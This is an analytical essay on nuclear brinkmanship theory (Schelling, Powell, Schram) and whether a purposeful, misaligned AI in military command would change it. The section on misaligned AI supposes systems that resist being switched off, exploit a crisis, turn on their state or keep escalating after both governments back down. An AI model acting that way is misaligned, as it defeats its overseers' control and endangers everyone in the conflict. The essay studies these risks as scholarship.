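# Random Accident and Purposeful AI as Sources of Risk in Nuclear Brinkmanship

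## How a shared risk of disaster works as a threat

Nuclear brinkmanship is a way of competing in a crisis between states that can destroy each other. Each side takes steps that raise the chance of a nuclear war neither wants, until one finds the chance too high and gives way. The American economist Thomas Schelling (1960) worked out the theory during the Cold War in *The Strategy of Conflict*. Political scientists still use it to explain episodes such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States blockaded Cuba to make the Soviet Union remove its missiles from the island. In Schelling's account, the danger comes mostly from accident, error and confusion. In a future crisis, some of it might come from an AI system with aims of its own, either inside one state's forces or outside anyone's control. Whether his argument would still hold depends on what kind of risk it requires.

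### The credibility problem

Two states have second-strike forces when each could absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker. In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, the political scientist Robert Powell (2003) describes the puzzle of how such states can coerce each other. Each can make any war do its rival more harm than the prize is worth, so a rival that believed the threat would back down. But the rival knows that whoever carries out the threat would be destroyed in return, and it can make the same threat itself. Neither side should therefore be able to force concessions from the other.

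Nuclear states still have disputes, so their arsenals do not simply cancel out. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram 2025) starts from disputes over something both sides value, but not enough to accept their own destruction for it. Most disputes between nuclear powers are of this sort. A threat to deliberately launch a nuclear strike over a blockaded city or a stretch of border is not believable, and both governments know that.

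Making the threat vague does not make it credible. A government might say only that it *may* retaliate and hope that the doubt is frightening enough. But Schelling argues that saying it may act also means saying it may not, which admits that the choice is still open. The opponent then only has to guess what the government will prefer when the time comes, and can easily guess that it will prefer to hold back. If the government does hold back, the opponent has more reason to expect the same next time.

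A threat also depends on assurance, the promise that a target who complies will be spared, though this gets less attention. Pauly and McDermott (2023), in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, point out that a target gives in only if it expects punishment for defiance and something better for submission. A state that expects to suffer whatever it does has no reason to concede. Schelling had also noticed that a threat of massive destruction may deter only if it carries an implied promise of no destruction for an enemy who complies.

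### Leaving part of the decision to chance

Schelling's way around the problem is for a state to threaten a risk of war rather than a decision to start one. The state enters a situation that might end in war whether or not anyone chooses it. The threat becomes "I may or may not, and even I can't be altogether sure." Schelling called this the threat that leaves something to chance, and he explained it with a series of analogies.

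In Schelling's best-known illustration of such a threat, two climbers are roped together near a chasm. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because that would kill them both. But the ground slopes towards the chasm, growing steeper, and is irregular enough that neither the climbers nor onlookers can tell exactly how likely a slip is. A climber who walks a few steps down the slope therefore endangers them both without choosing to die. The threat depends on this chance of slipping, and going near a sharp edge with firm footing would frighten no one. The other climber can give him what he wants or wait, hoping he loses his nerve first.

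The chess game comes from a later book, *Arms and Influence* (1966), and shows the difference between the two kinds of threat more clearly. Schelling adds disaster to the usual outcomes of win, lose and draw, and it is worse for both players than losing. Under his first rule, disaster follows automatically once one player's queen and the other player's knight have both crossed the middle of the board. Good players never reach that position, because whoever crosses first deters the other from crossing, which would knowingly bring on disaster.

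He then changes the rule so that the referee rolls a die when queen and knight are both across. If it lands on one, both players suffer the disaster. Otherwise play continues, and the referee rolls again if both pieces are still across after the next move. Under this rule a player might be willing to cross second, since one roll carries a risk of about 17% and two rolls about 31%. Either player can stop the rolling by pulling a piece back, so the outcome depends on which of them will sit through more rolls.

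The black box is the purest case. It holds a roulette wheel and a device that would certainly provoke total war. The wheel spins once a day, and both sides know the fixed chance that a spin will set off the device. The owner switches the box on, shows the rival that nothing the owner can do will stop it, and explains that it will run until the rival meets the owner's demands. The rival then has no reason to doubt whether the owner will carry out the threat, because the owner has no decision left to make. Schelling adds that a more automatic mechanism may be less risky, because the rival gains less by waiting to see whether the owner means it.

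He also gives an example involving states. A European country with a small nuclear force tells the Soviet Union to leave Hungary or suffer terrible damage. Moscow ignores the threat because nobody can imagine the country doing anything so suicidal. Suppose the country instead sends one missile a day over Soviet territory, each carrying a warhead that a random device may detonate. The country has still not chosen all-out war, but it has made one likely enough that Moscow must consider how long to tolerate the missiles.

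This is compellence, coercion meant to make an opponent act or stop acting, whereas deterrence only keeps him from starting. The difference affects how large the threat should be. A deterrent threat does no harm while the opponent stays put, so an oversized one is merely superfluous. A compellent threat of the black-box kind endangers both sides from the moment its owner switches it on until the opponent complies. If the daily chance of war is too high, war may come before he has had time to obey. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven't got but one more day*, a game-theoretic study of the Cuban crisis, describe the result as a window in which the risk had to be high enough for the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to give way and low enough for President Kennedy to tolerate.

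### How much risk a state will run

The width of that window depends on what each side stands to gain and lose. Powell makes this exact with the notion of resolve, written R: the largest risk of disaster a state will run in order to prevail. Give the state three possible outcomes. It prevails, which is worth W. It quits, which is worth Q, usually a negative number. Or events get out of control, which is worth -D. (Powell writes the cost of submitting as a positive number s, so that his s is -Q here.)

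Suppose the state knew that it would prevail if it ran a total risk r and came through. Running the risk is then worth (1 - r)W - rD. Quitting is worth Q. The state runs the risk as long as

(1 - r)W - rD ≥ Q.

Collecting the terms in r gives W - Q ≥ r(W + D), so the largest acceptable risk is

R = (W - Q) / (W + D).

A state's resolve, R, is how much better winning is for it than quitting, divided by how much better winning is than disaster. Two states with identical arsenals can therefore differ in resolve. R is higher for a state that cares more about the prize or would suffer more from backing down, and lower for a state with more to lose in a nuclear war.

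Take some invented numbers. Let prevailing be worth 10, quitting -2 and disaster -230. Then R = 12/240, or 5%.

Schelling imagines exposing both sides to a 1% chance of enormous disaster for every week that the opponent fails to comply. This is a hazard rate, the chance that disaster occurs in the next unit of time given that it has not occurred yet. The total risk after n weeks is 1 - 0.99^n, which grows a little more slowly than simple addition because each week's risk applies only if the earlier weeks passed safely. The total is 4.9% after five weeks and 5.9% after six, so a state with R = 5% would enter a contest it was sure to win if it lasted five weeks but not if it lasted six.

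A rival might have R = 10%, either because it hates backing down more (Q = -14, with the other numbers unchanged) or because it has less to lose in a war (D = 110). This rival can hold out for ten weeks, at a total risk of 9.6%, but not for eleven, when the total risk would be 10.5%.

States care about the risk of disaster, and time matters only because that risk builds up as the crisis continues. If the weekly risk climbed from 1% to 2% to 3%, the first state would reach its limit after two weeks instead of five, having run a total risk of about 3%. Powell credits the economist Barry Nalebuff with the general result that when crises become dangerous faster, states drop out sooner, and the risk they run in equilibrium does not depend on how steeply the danger grows.

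The estimates from 1962 show how large R can be, if one believes them. According to Dixit and colleagues, Kennedy put the chance of war at 20% on the day the blockade took effect, and others attribute to him a later figure of between one in three and even. For a leader to accept a 20% risk of disaster knowingly, the gap between winning and quitting must be at least a fifth of the gap between winning and disaster. With W and Q as above, D could be no more than 50, which seems too low given how people usually talk about nuclear war. Part of the explanation may be that "war" in Kennedy's estimate did not always mean the worst kind. Another part is that the leaders may not have known in time what they were accepting, since a state can pass its own limit without ever having agreed to. Daniel Ellsberg, then a junior participant in one of the working groups, shared with his immediate superiors an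 estimate of between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. He later decided that the higher figures had been right, because he had not known how far the people at the top were losing control, and they realised it only late.

### Why a crisis needs uncertainty

If both states knew these numbers, there would be no contest. Suppose the 5% state knows that its rival will last twice as long. Quitting on the first day is worth -2. Holding out for three weeks and then quitting means a 3% chance of losing 230 and a 97% chance of losing 2, which is worth about -8.8. The state gains nothing by holding out, so it never starts the contest. Powell argues that the same holds if neither side knows the other's exact resolve but both know whose is greater.

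In Powell's account, crises therefore arise only when the balance of resolve is uncertain. Each side then thinks it may well be the more resolute one, and each may escalate, expecting the other to back down. As time passes and neither quits, each learns that the other is more resolute than it had supposed, until one decides that the remaining chance of winning no longer justifies the risk. Powell compares this to an auction in which states bid risk. The higher bidder wins, but both sides bear the amount of risk the loser bid, because the danger stops growing when the loser drops out.

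The Cuban crisis fits this reasonably well. Dixit and colleagues ask why the Soviet leaders sent the missiles if they could have foreseen the outcome. The Soviet leaders must have thought Washington might accept the missiles as an accomplished fact, as Moscow had accepted American missiles in Turkey. Washington was guessing too, unaware that by 25 October the Soviet leadership was ready to withdraw in exchange for a promise not to invade Cuba, while also looking for a better deal.

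Uncertainty also makes states stop well short of their limits, because R is the most a state would risk for a sure win, and no win is sure in a real crisis. In Powell's worked example, each side thinks the other's resolve is equally likely to be above or below 10%, and a state whose own resolve is 10% runs a risk of only about 1.5%. At Schelling's rate, the state would reach that risk in a week and a half, while it would take ten weeks to reach its limit.

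The choice over a single week shows why the gap is so wide. Powell does not give this step, but it follows from payoffs of his kind. Suppose the 5% state considers staying one more week and then quitting if the rival has not given way. Staying adds a 1% chance of disaster, and the state gains only if the rival gives way during that week. With the numbers above, staying is better than quitting at once only if the chance of the rival giving way that week is at least 19%. For the rival with D = 110, the threshold is 9%. To stay, a state needs a fairly definite reason to think the other side is about to give way, and it needs such a reason again the following week.

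The total danger is greatest when the balance of resolve is unclear. Powell traces how the risk changes as one state comes to look tougher to the other. While it looks weak, the balance clearly favors its opponent and the states run little risk. As it looks tougher, the balance becomes less clear and the risk rises. When it looks very tough, the balance clearly favors it and the risk falls.

### What the argument asks of the risk

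The threat depends on four properties of the risk. Schelling does not list them, but his examples rely on each one, and the later models mostly include them as assumptions.

First, the risk serves no one's purpose. Schelling argues that the uncertain part of the decision must come from outside the threatener's control: chance, accident, faulty machinery, a process nobody fully understands, or (in a phrase he does not develop there) the influence of third parties. Risk that comes from accident, error or friction and advances nobody's aims can be called undirected risk. For example, Dixit and colleagues retell a recent account of a Soviet submarine that had surfaced at night among American ships during the Cuban crisis. Its captain mistook flares from American aircraft for an attack and ordered a dive and the preparation of a nuclear torpedo. A senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, was still outside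 because a signalman had got stuck with his searchlight in the conning tower. Arkhipov therefore saw the Americans flashing an apology, and the captain cancelled the order.

The jam in the conning tower was an accident. When the risk of war comes from accidents, two states can disagree about the odds, but neither has to consider whether the source of the risk has aims of its own or will increase the danger when they seem close to settling. Chance also makes the threat credible, because the threatener only has to persuade its opponent that war might happen, not that it would choose war.

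Second, the risk threatens both sides. If only one side were in danger, it would face an ordinary threat and the other would have no reason to hurry. Powell's condition is that both states must consider disaster worse than giving in. Dixit and colleagues allow for leaders who do not. In their model, each side alone knows how bad catastrophe would be for it, and a leader who considers catastrophe less bad than losing never concedes, however high the risk. In Powell's formula, that leader has an R above 100%.

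The two states face the same event with the same probability, but their stakes can differ because each has its own W, Q and D. Missile defence is a useful example because it changes one side's D but not the chance mechanism. If a defence halved the expected damage to the 5% state, from 230 to 115, its effective resolve would rise to 9.6%, nearly level with the rival's. Powell finds that in a confrontation between the United States and a smaller nuclear state, missile defence is likely to raise the chance that a nuclear weapon lands on American soil until the defence is very good, because the United States presses harder and the balance of resolve becomes less clear.

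Third, the risk rises and falls with what the states do. Schelling hopes that Soviet leaders will see the danger of all-out war grow when they intimidate their neighbours and shrink when they relax the pressure. He insists that to raise the risk, a government has to do something that leaves everyone a little less sure of keeping matters under control, such as widening the area of fighting or bringing in a new kind of weapon. It cannot just announce that it was 2% ready for war yesterday and is 7% ready today.

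The formal models differ in how much influence they give states over the risk. In Powell's 2003 version and in the model of the Cuban crisis, states can only stay or quit, and the danger grows at its own pace while they stay. In Schram's model, they can also affect the risk by changing how long the fighting lasts. He assumes that the hazard of nuclear escalation is constant during a conventional war, and that wars between evenly matched armies last longer. If the nuclear hazard is 1% a week and his scaling constant for conventional endings is 0.05 (both figures are illustrative), a war that each side has an even chance of winning has a 4.8% chance of ending in a nuclear exchange. If one side has a 90% chance of winning, the war usually ends sooner and the figure drops to 1.8%. A government afraid of accidents might therefore act more aggressively, to end the fighting sooner. Schram thinks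 this helps to explain the Soviet repression of the Hungarian uprising in 1956.

This part of the theory is still in dispute. *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), a later paper by Powell, notes that the standard accounts largely assume away the military balance, though decision makers in some real crises seem to have traded off military power against risk. *Threading the Needle* (2025) treats the same trade-off as a dilemma for anyone using conventional force against a nuclear-armed opponent, because actions that pressure the opponent also make escalation more likely. None of these authors doubts that the states' own conduct changes the risk, but they disagree about which conduct does so and whether it raises or lowers the risk.

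The fourth property is that the risk ends when one side withdraws. Otherwise the threat would give its target no reason to concede, since conceding would not make it safer. The models treat this ending as complete and immediate. In the Cuban model, the game stops as soon as a player concedes, and conceding is the only control either player has over the danger. Schelling is more cautious, writing that the sooner the Russians leave Hungary, the sooner the risk "from this cause" will be "terminated or reduced". He also grants that the black box might go off before a willing enemy had time to comply.

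The 1962 crisis took several weeks to end. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal on 28 October, but the American Joint Chiefs of Staff still wanted an air strike, and construction at the missile sites continued for a few days. The two governments settled the last details only on 20 November. Still, the danger fell once Khrushchev backed down, because the people on both sides who could have prolonged it mostly took orders from leaders who wanted it to end. If some risk remained after a side backed down, backing down would be worth less to that side, and the calculations above would change.

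### Misaligned and purposeful AI

A misaligned AI pursues objectives other than those its developers or operators intended. A warning system that mistakes a flock of birds for a missile is not misaligned; it has made an error, which its operators could fix with better data. But if engineers trained a system to keep a radar network running, and it came to protect uptime even against officers who wanted the network switched off, it would be misaligned, though it might work very well.

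A purposeful AI chooses its actions for their expected effect on some objective and adapts when circumstances change, for example by looking for another route when one is blocked. It need not be conscious or malicious, and it may be entirely loyal. A good autopilot is purposeful in a small way. Schelling's argument runs into trouble when a system is both purposeful and misaligned, so that it plans competently for something its operators do not want.

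In a nuclear crisis, a purposeful AI system might respond to what the two governments do next, while faulty code does not. People who write about AI risk often class both as malfunctions, which does no harm for many purposes but hides this difference in a nuclear crisis. For example, ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarises the 2026 International AI Safety Report by placing a hypothesised "loss of control", in which an AI system operates beyond anyone's control, in the same category as fabricated information and faulty code.

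Three kinds of conduct would be worrying. In each, "principal" means the state the system is supposed to act for.

- The system might exploit the crisis, using the confusion to gain something it could not get in quiet times, or keeping the confusion going for that reason. The risk would then serve someone's purpose.
- It might turn on its principal. A state that had counted on the system as part of its own strength would find some of the danger pointed at itself, and perhaps more of it than its rival faced.
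- It might refuse to stop. Both governments could back down and the system could carry on, so that withdrawal no longer ended the risk.

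## The view that an uncontrolled AI is one more source of chance

Someone could accept that an AI system might have aims of its own and still deny that this changes Schelling's argument. Governments in a crisis have always depended on people and machines they could not fully control. On this view, a misaligned AI adds to the danger much as a nervous radar crew does, and the two states still bargain over the total risk. Neither Schelling nor the later modellers wrote about misaligned AI, so anyone who holds this view has to build it from their work on other subjects.

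### Unruly agents in Schelling's account

Besides mentioning third-party influence in passing, Schelling gives another sign that he had agents in mind. In the same chapter, he lists panic, madness and mischief, along with false alarms and mechanical failure, as ways a general war might start inadvertently. Mischief is deliberate and done for a reason, even if a poor one, yet Schelling counts the resulting war as inadvertent because the government did not intend it.

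Schelling returns to agents with their own ideas when he discusses how large a threat should be. One reason to threaten a risk of war instead of certain war is that the enemy may be unable to stop, either because puppets or satellites are carrying out his operations or because he has lost control of his own agents, allies or commanders. If the threat was a one-in-twenty chance of war and the enemy's clients press on anyway, the threatener still has nineteen chances in twenty of avoiding war. These agents all belong to the enemy, and Schelling mentions them as a reason for moderation, not as the source of the risk. But he plainly thinks a state can coerce a government that controls only part of its own side, since the moderate threat may still deter "anything that is still within his control". The same would apply to a government that had lost control of an AI system but still controlled its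 army.

Schelling's list of moves by which a threatener can raise the risk includes taking on headstrong allies and collaborators, along with introducing new weapons and enlarging the area of conflict. A headstrong ally wants something and will not wait for permission, so a state that takes one on brings another will into the crisis.

Schelling finds the problem inside governments too. People who share in a decision have different values and different estimates of the enemy, and someone acting on delegated authority may not be able to reproduce the decision a president or cabinet would have made. People now describe a misaligned AI in similar terms, as an agent with delegated power whose values differ from its principal's. For Schelling, this is an ordinary reason why even a calm government cannot fully predict its own response. He also mentions proposals for "nuclear sharing", whose whole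 appeal was the difference in aims, since they would put the means of retaliation in the hands of whoever was most resolved to use them.

Schelling points out that this kind of threat can be an unplanned by-product of precautions a government had good reason to take, and that it may exist whether or not the government realises it. A state that connected an unreliable AI to its forces to save time would create such a threat. Getting through one crisis without an accident would not show that the system was safe, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette does not show that the game is safe.

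These passages show that his "chance" was never purely mechanical, but they are weaker evidence that he had worked out what follows when the chance comes from an agent. He mentions the agents in subordinate clauses and lists, while the examples he reasons through step by step use a slippery slope, a die and a roulette wheel.

### Why motive drops out of the calculation

A better argument for the view, which does not depend on Schelling's wording, is that any state unable to predict an agent has to treat the agent's conduct as a probability, whatever the agent wants. Insurers treat burglary this way, because they need to know only how often it happens, even though every burglar has a motive.

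The condition for staying in a crisis likewise weighs the total risk against the payoffs from winning, quitting and disaster. It doesn't include the cause of the disaster, since a warhead does the same damage whether a worn-out switch or a scheming AI launched it.

The state in the earlier example has a resolve of 5% and faces a 1% chance of disaster each week. If an AI system adds a separate 1% weekly chance, the combined weekly risk is just under 2%, and the total reaches 3.9% after two weeks and 5.9% after three. The state's limit falls from five weeks to two. If Nalebuff's result applies, an uncontrolled AI would shorten crises without making them more dangerous overall.

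This holds only if the states know about the extra hazard. Suppose the state believes the weekly risk is still 1% and stays for five weeks. It thinks it has run a 4.9% risk, but the true risk is 9.6%. A defender of this view can reply that states have always been able to underestimate the risk of ordinary accidents, as Ellsberg did in 1962.

Schelling comes close to making the argument himself in his next chapter, on surprise attack. He considers two sides that would both rather have peace but fear that the other may strike first. He starts by giving each side a fixed chance of attacking when it should not. The side might be irrational, it might secretly prefer to attack, or someone might launch its force by mistake. Schelling leaves the cause open because the other side's problem is the same in each case.

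Suppose, for illustration, that each side gets 1 if neither attacks, 0.5 if it strikes alone, -0.5 if it holds back and the other strikes, and 0 if both strike. If the other side has a 10% chance of attacking, holding back is worth 0.85 and striking 0.45. Both sides therefore hold back, and the chance that at least one attacks anyway is 19%, which is the two separate 10% chances combined, with nothing added by fear of the other side. Striking becomes the better choice only when the other side's chance of attacking passes 50%. Then one side strikes out of caution, the other expects this, and war is certain. Only the size of that chance matters in this calculation. But Schelling also calls it "exogenous", meaning that it comes from outside the model rather than from the players' dealings with each other.

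Recent writing on AI and nuclear weapons often takes the same approach. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, expects the weak points of digital command systems to become new sources of accidental risk. He counts catalytic escalation, which a third party causes on purpose, as a form of unintentional escalation, and he likens an automated launch system to the black box. He thinks the dangers outweigh any bargaining benefit. But he allows that when a threat comes from outside both participants, the crisis may become less of a test of wills, and the side that steps back may lose less reputation and status. This smaller loss raises Q, the value of quitting, in Powell's formula for resolve. If the state with a resolve of 5% lost nothing by yielding, Q would rise from -2 to 0, its resolve would fall to 4.2%, and it would give way a little earlier.

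### AI as a higher hazard rate

Schram's model of conventional war between nuclear states makes this view precise enough to calculate with. Once fighting starts, two processes race to end it. Nuclear escalation arrives at a hazard rate n. A conventional victory for one side or the other arrives at the rate a/(p(1 - p)), where p is the defender's chance of winning and a is a scaling constant. This second rate is lowest when the sides are evenly matched. The total rate at which the war ends is

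h = n + a/(p(1 - p)),

and the chance that it ends in a nuclear exchange is the nuclear share of that total, n/h. The expected length of the war is 1/h.

Schram says that n is higher when states are more accident-prone, keep larger arsenals, fight near critical nuclear sites, use tactical nuclear weapons, or decentralise or automate their launch decisions. He also lists "agency problems" as a route to escalation, in which soldiers or operators do things that a single rational decision maker would not want. A misaligned AI would fit that description, and the equations would not need to change.

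We can keep a at 0.05, as in the earlier example, and assume that automation raises n from its starting value of 1% a week. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured n.

| Nuclear hazard per week (n) | Chance of nuclear exchange, even match (p = 0.5) | Chance of nuclear exchange, lopsided match (p = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.8% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| 5% | 20.0% | 8.3% |
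| 10% | 33.3% | 15.3% |

Doubling the hazard almost doubles the chance of catastrophe. It doesn't fully double because a higher n also shortens the war, from an average of 4.8 weeks to 4.5 in the even match. A lopsided war at the doubled hazard is still less dangerous than an even war at the original one.

The added hazard also changes who can deter whom. In Schram's model, a defender deters a challenger only if the defender would fight and the challenger would do badly enough in the fight to prefer not to start it. If v is the value of the prize, N the cost of a nuclear exchange and c the weekly cost of conventional fighting, the defender will fight only if p is at least 1 - av/(c + nN), and the challenger will stay away only if p is at least av/(c + nN). The defender has to build enough conventional strength for p to meet the higher of these two thresholds.

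Suppose that N is 50, c is 0.5 for both sides, and both value the prize at 16. When n is 1%, the defender needs an 80% chance of winning to deter the challenger. When n is 2%, it needs only 53%, because the challenger is more afraid of the war. If both sides value the prize at only 8, the effect reverses. The defender then needs a 60% chance of winning when n is 1% and 73% when n is 2%, because at the higher hazard it becomes the reluctant side and will fight only with better odds. So, without any assumption about the system's goals, one can conclude that a more dangerous launch system would help a state defend what both sides care about most and hurt it in lesser disputes.

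The calculation is possible because n is fixed from outside. Schram's players make no moves once the war has begun, so the hazard stays constant throughout, whoever is winning and however close the two governments are to a settlement. In an extension, he lets the defender choose the level of nuclear instability in advance. The defender sometimes raises it to frighten the challenger and sometimes lowers it to make its own willingness to fight more believable. This extension covers a government that decides how far to automate, but nothing that happens during the war can change the level the defender has chosen. Schram suggests that later models should let states drop out while the fighting continues, which would make the states more responsive without changing the hazard.

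### How people respond to an automated threat

If an AI system is one more source of chance, handing the launch decision to a machine should work as a brinkmanship tactic. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Delegating Destruction* that it may work better than older tactics. When a government puts missiles on high alert or gives launch authority to junior officers, a person still has to decide to fire, and the opponent may doubt that anyone would. The fact that firing would be suicidal does not affect a computer's decision unless its programmers have made it take this into account.

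The Soviet system known as Dead Hand or Perimeter is a partial precedent. Once activated, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to monitor for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and the communications link to the leadership was dead, it passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. A person still made the final decision, and the system's purpose was to guarantee retaliation. A later essay, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), contrasts this defensive use with an offensive one, in which a state seizes territory and uses automation to keep others from intervening.

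Their experiment tests the offensive case. Respondents in the UK read about a Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. President Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the UK and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In the non-automated version, he decides whether to launch. In the automated version, Russia's AI systems will launch automatically if early-warning sensors detect the NATO action, and British and American intelligence agencies confirm that the system is switched on.

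Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment three times. In September 2023, 800 members of the British public each saw one of the two versions. In February 2024, the researchers repeated the experiment with about 1,060 members of the public. This time they removed the statement that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, because they thought it might have exaggerated the contrast. In October 2024, 117 members of parliament read both versions in random order.

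In the first study, respondents thought Russia was about 12 percentage points more likely to use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line when the threat was automated. Of those who faced the automated threat, 20% strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% when Putin controlled the threat. Respondents in the second study also found the automated threat more credible, but the difference in willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

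The members of parliament answered differently. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that they put the chance of nuclear use at 39.1% under the automated threat and 38.5% under the non-automated one, which is no real difference. Yet they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. They put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3% when Putin issued only a vague warning with no explicit nuclear threat, so for them, making the threat explicit raised its credibility more than automating it did.

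The politicians gave the same odds but reached different decisions, which is awkward for the view that only the odds matter. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimate for a machine, which nobody can reason or bargain with, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. But being unsure of a probability should not by itself change the choice. Someone who weighs outcomes only by their likelihood would treat an even chance of a 20% or 60% risk as a 40% risk. For the uncertainty to matter, the politicians would also have to dislike unknown odds. Schwartz and Horowitz also suggest that the politicians thought it would be easier to explain to voters why they had given way to an unprecedented machine, which is compatible with the view that an uncontrolled AI is one more source of chance. The effect is small, at 0.18 points on a seven-point scale,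 and comes from 117 people.

Schwartz and Horowitz asked respondents how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO stayed behind the line. In the first study, automation raised that estimate by just over 13 points. Among the members of parliament, the estimates were 28.2% with automation and 26.3% without, too close to count as a difference. The researchers suggest that fear of an accident might encourage a target to back down, but their question was about accidents that happen even though the target has complied. In the first study, automation raised the apparent danger of complying by about as much as the apparent danger of defying, so it should have given respondents little extra reason to concede. Perhaps respondents assumed that Russia would switch the system off once NATO had stayed out, but the researchers did not ask them about this.

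None of the three studies tests a misaligned AI. The system in the story is set to launch if it detects a specified NATO action. It might malfunction, but it has no aim that Putin did not give it, and NATO can avoid that action by keeping its missiles and strike aircraft out of the fight. The experiment shows how people respond when a leader gives up a choice. They might respond differently to a system that could launch, or hold back, for reasons unknown to both governments.

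### The assumption about odds

The view that an uncontrolled AI changes nothing essential about brinkmanship assumes that probabilities can describe the AI's behavior and that these probabilities do not depend on what it stands to gain. They may be high, the two governments may disagree about them, and they may rise when the states put their forces on alert, as the chance of an ordinary accident does. The assumption fails if they rise because a war or a longer crisis would get the AI something it wants.

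Schelling's fixed chance of attack, Schram's n and the launch rule in the Estonian scenario all meet this condition, because in each case the author set the value or rule before the crisis began. The models cannot show whether a real AI system would meet it, because that depends on the system. The insurer's rate for burglary is good enough while burglars choose houses more or less at random, but it would be badly wrong for a customer whose burglar knew when the house would be empty and waited for that week.

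## The view that crisis risk always ran through someone's choice

Pauly and McDermott build a theory of brinkmanship on the point that much of the danger in past nuclear crises came from people's decisions. They argue that an accident can kill a pilot or sink a ship but cannot start a nuclear war by itself, because someone still has to decide how to respond. Even if a nuclear weapon went off by mistake, there would be no nuclear war until a leader retaliated with another. The one exception they allow is a doomsday machine that fires without further orders.

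Schelling (1960) had already made the point in a magazine article, *Meteors, Mischief, and War*: "Accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." In a roundtable on the newer theory, also titled *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023), Jacques Hymans recalled a similar argument about 1914 by the historian Marc Trachtenberg. Trachtenberg holds that the German chancellor gave up trying to keep the peace that July and let events proceed, rather than losing control of them. Other historians dispute this reading.

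On this view, the weekly risk of war is the chance of a serious incident multiplied by the chance that someone responds to it in a way that leads to war. To use invented figures, a 10% chance of an incident and a 10% chance of such a response give a risk of 1% a week. The two chances can move in opposite directions, which is why Schelling distinguishes a force that is prone to accidents from one that is prone to accidental war. Bombers that stay in the air around the clock may have more accidents than bombers on the ground, but they would survive a surprise attack, so their government has less need to react within minutes. If keeping them in the air doubled the chance of an incident to 20% but cut the chance of a response that leads to war to 2%, the weekly risk would fall to 0.4%.

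### Whether anything is left to chance

Powell started from much the same observation but reached the opposite conclusion. In a 1985 article that Pauly and McDermott quote, he argued that Schelling's threat depends on a leader irrationally choosing to start an all-out nuclear war. Between states with second-strike forces, that choice is just as suicidal after an accident as before one, so a leader who understands this will never make it. The risk of war is then zero, whatever accidents occur. In Powell's words, "there is nothing to be left to chance". Limited strikes would also stay limited, because no leader would take the final step to all-out war.

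Schelling's article contains one possible reply, which is that fear of a surprise attack can make striking first look like the cautious choice. But this works only if striking first brings a large advantage, and Schelling finds it hard to imagine an accidental war without such an advantage. The reply is therefore weakest in the case Powell has in mind, where neither side could disarm the other.

Pauly and McDermott reply that leaders are not reliably rational. A leader may want revenge or misread what the enemy is doing, and the rival knows this. The chance in Schelling's threat comes from not knowing what a frightened or angry person will decide, so the leader does not have to give up the decision.

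Pauly and McDermott also criticise Powell's later models, in which the danger returns as undirected risk (Powell calls it "autonomous") that grows by itself while the crisis lasts. They object that leaders often create risks on purpose, for instance by putting forces on alert, and that somebody has to decide how to respond to each incident. Powell's 2015 paper, in which states trade military power against risk, partly meets the first objection but not the second.

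A defender of fixed odds could rightly answer that a leader's temper is one more thing to put a probability on, but that probability would depend on what the incident looked like, whom the leader blamed and how the rival had behaved beforehand. A hazard rate set before the crisis leaves out these factors.

The historical record seems to favour Powell, but it is too short to tell a zero risk from a small one. Joshua Rovner, a contributor to the debate among Hymans and colleagues, points out that nuclear-armed leaders have had many opportunities to escalate in eight decades and have not taken them. He suggests that fear of the weapons outweighs anger and panic. But if there had been 20 serious crises, each with a 1% risk of nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war in all of them would still have been 82%.

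### Accidents, self-control and control of others

Pauly and McDermott sort the sources of danger into three mechanisms. The most familiar is accidents, which include collisions, stray warning shots and attacks on airliners, such as the Korean airliner that Soviet forces shot down in 1983. Leaders can make accidents more likely by moving forces close to the enemy or loosening the controls on weapons. An accident adds to the risk by giving leaders a decision to make. Pauly and McDermott redraw Schelling's slope as a cliff with ledges. A climber who slips lands on a lower ledge, perhaps injured, and can still choose between climbing back and jumping.

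Leaders tend to misjudge this kind of danger. They overestimate their control over events and, as the political scientist Robert Jervis argued, see the divisions in their own government but assume the rival's is united. Rovner concludes from this that a threat based on accidents works only on a rival who believes accidents can happen, and that a leader who thinks the other side is highly disciplined may assume an accident was ordered.

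The second mechanism is a loss of self-control, in which the leader keeps the authority to decide but panics, loses his temper or acts on a false alarm. Pauly and McDermott cite experiments in which anger made people take more risks and fear made them more cautious. The same incident might therefore push one leader to escalate and another to concede, and the rival cannot be sure which kind of leader it faces.

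A leader cannot easily fake madness. In October 1969, President Nixon sent nuclear-armed bombers towards Soviet airspace to make North Vietnam think he might do anything to end the war there. The North Vietnamese believed he was calculating and putting on an act. Even if they had thought he was mad, they would have had no reason to expect that conceding would stop him.

The third mechanism is the loss of control over others, when somebody else makes the choice, such as a commander with delegated authority, an officer who disobeys or an ally. Pauly and McDermott also include limited war, in which one side leaves the last chance to avoid disaster to its enemy. In September 1944, the head of British Bomber Command, Arthur Harris, received clear instructions to concentrate on German oil and transport. He kept bombing cities, and only 6% of the next month's bomb tonnage went to oil targets.

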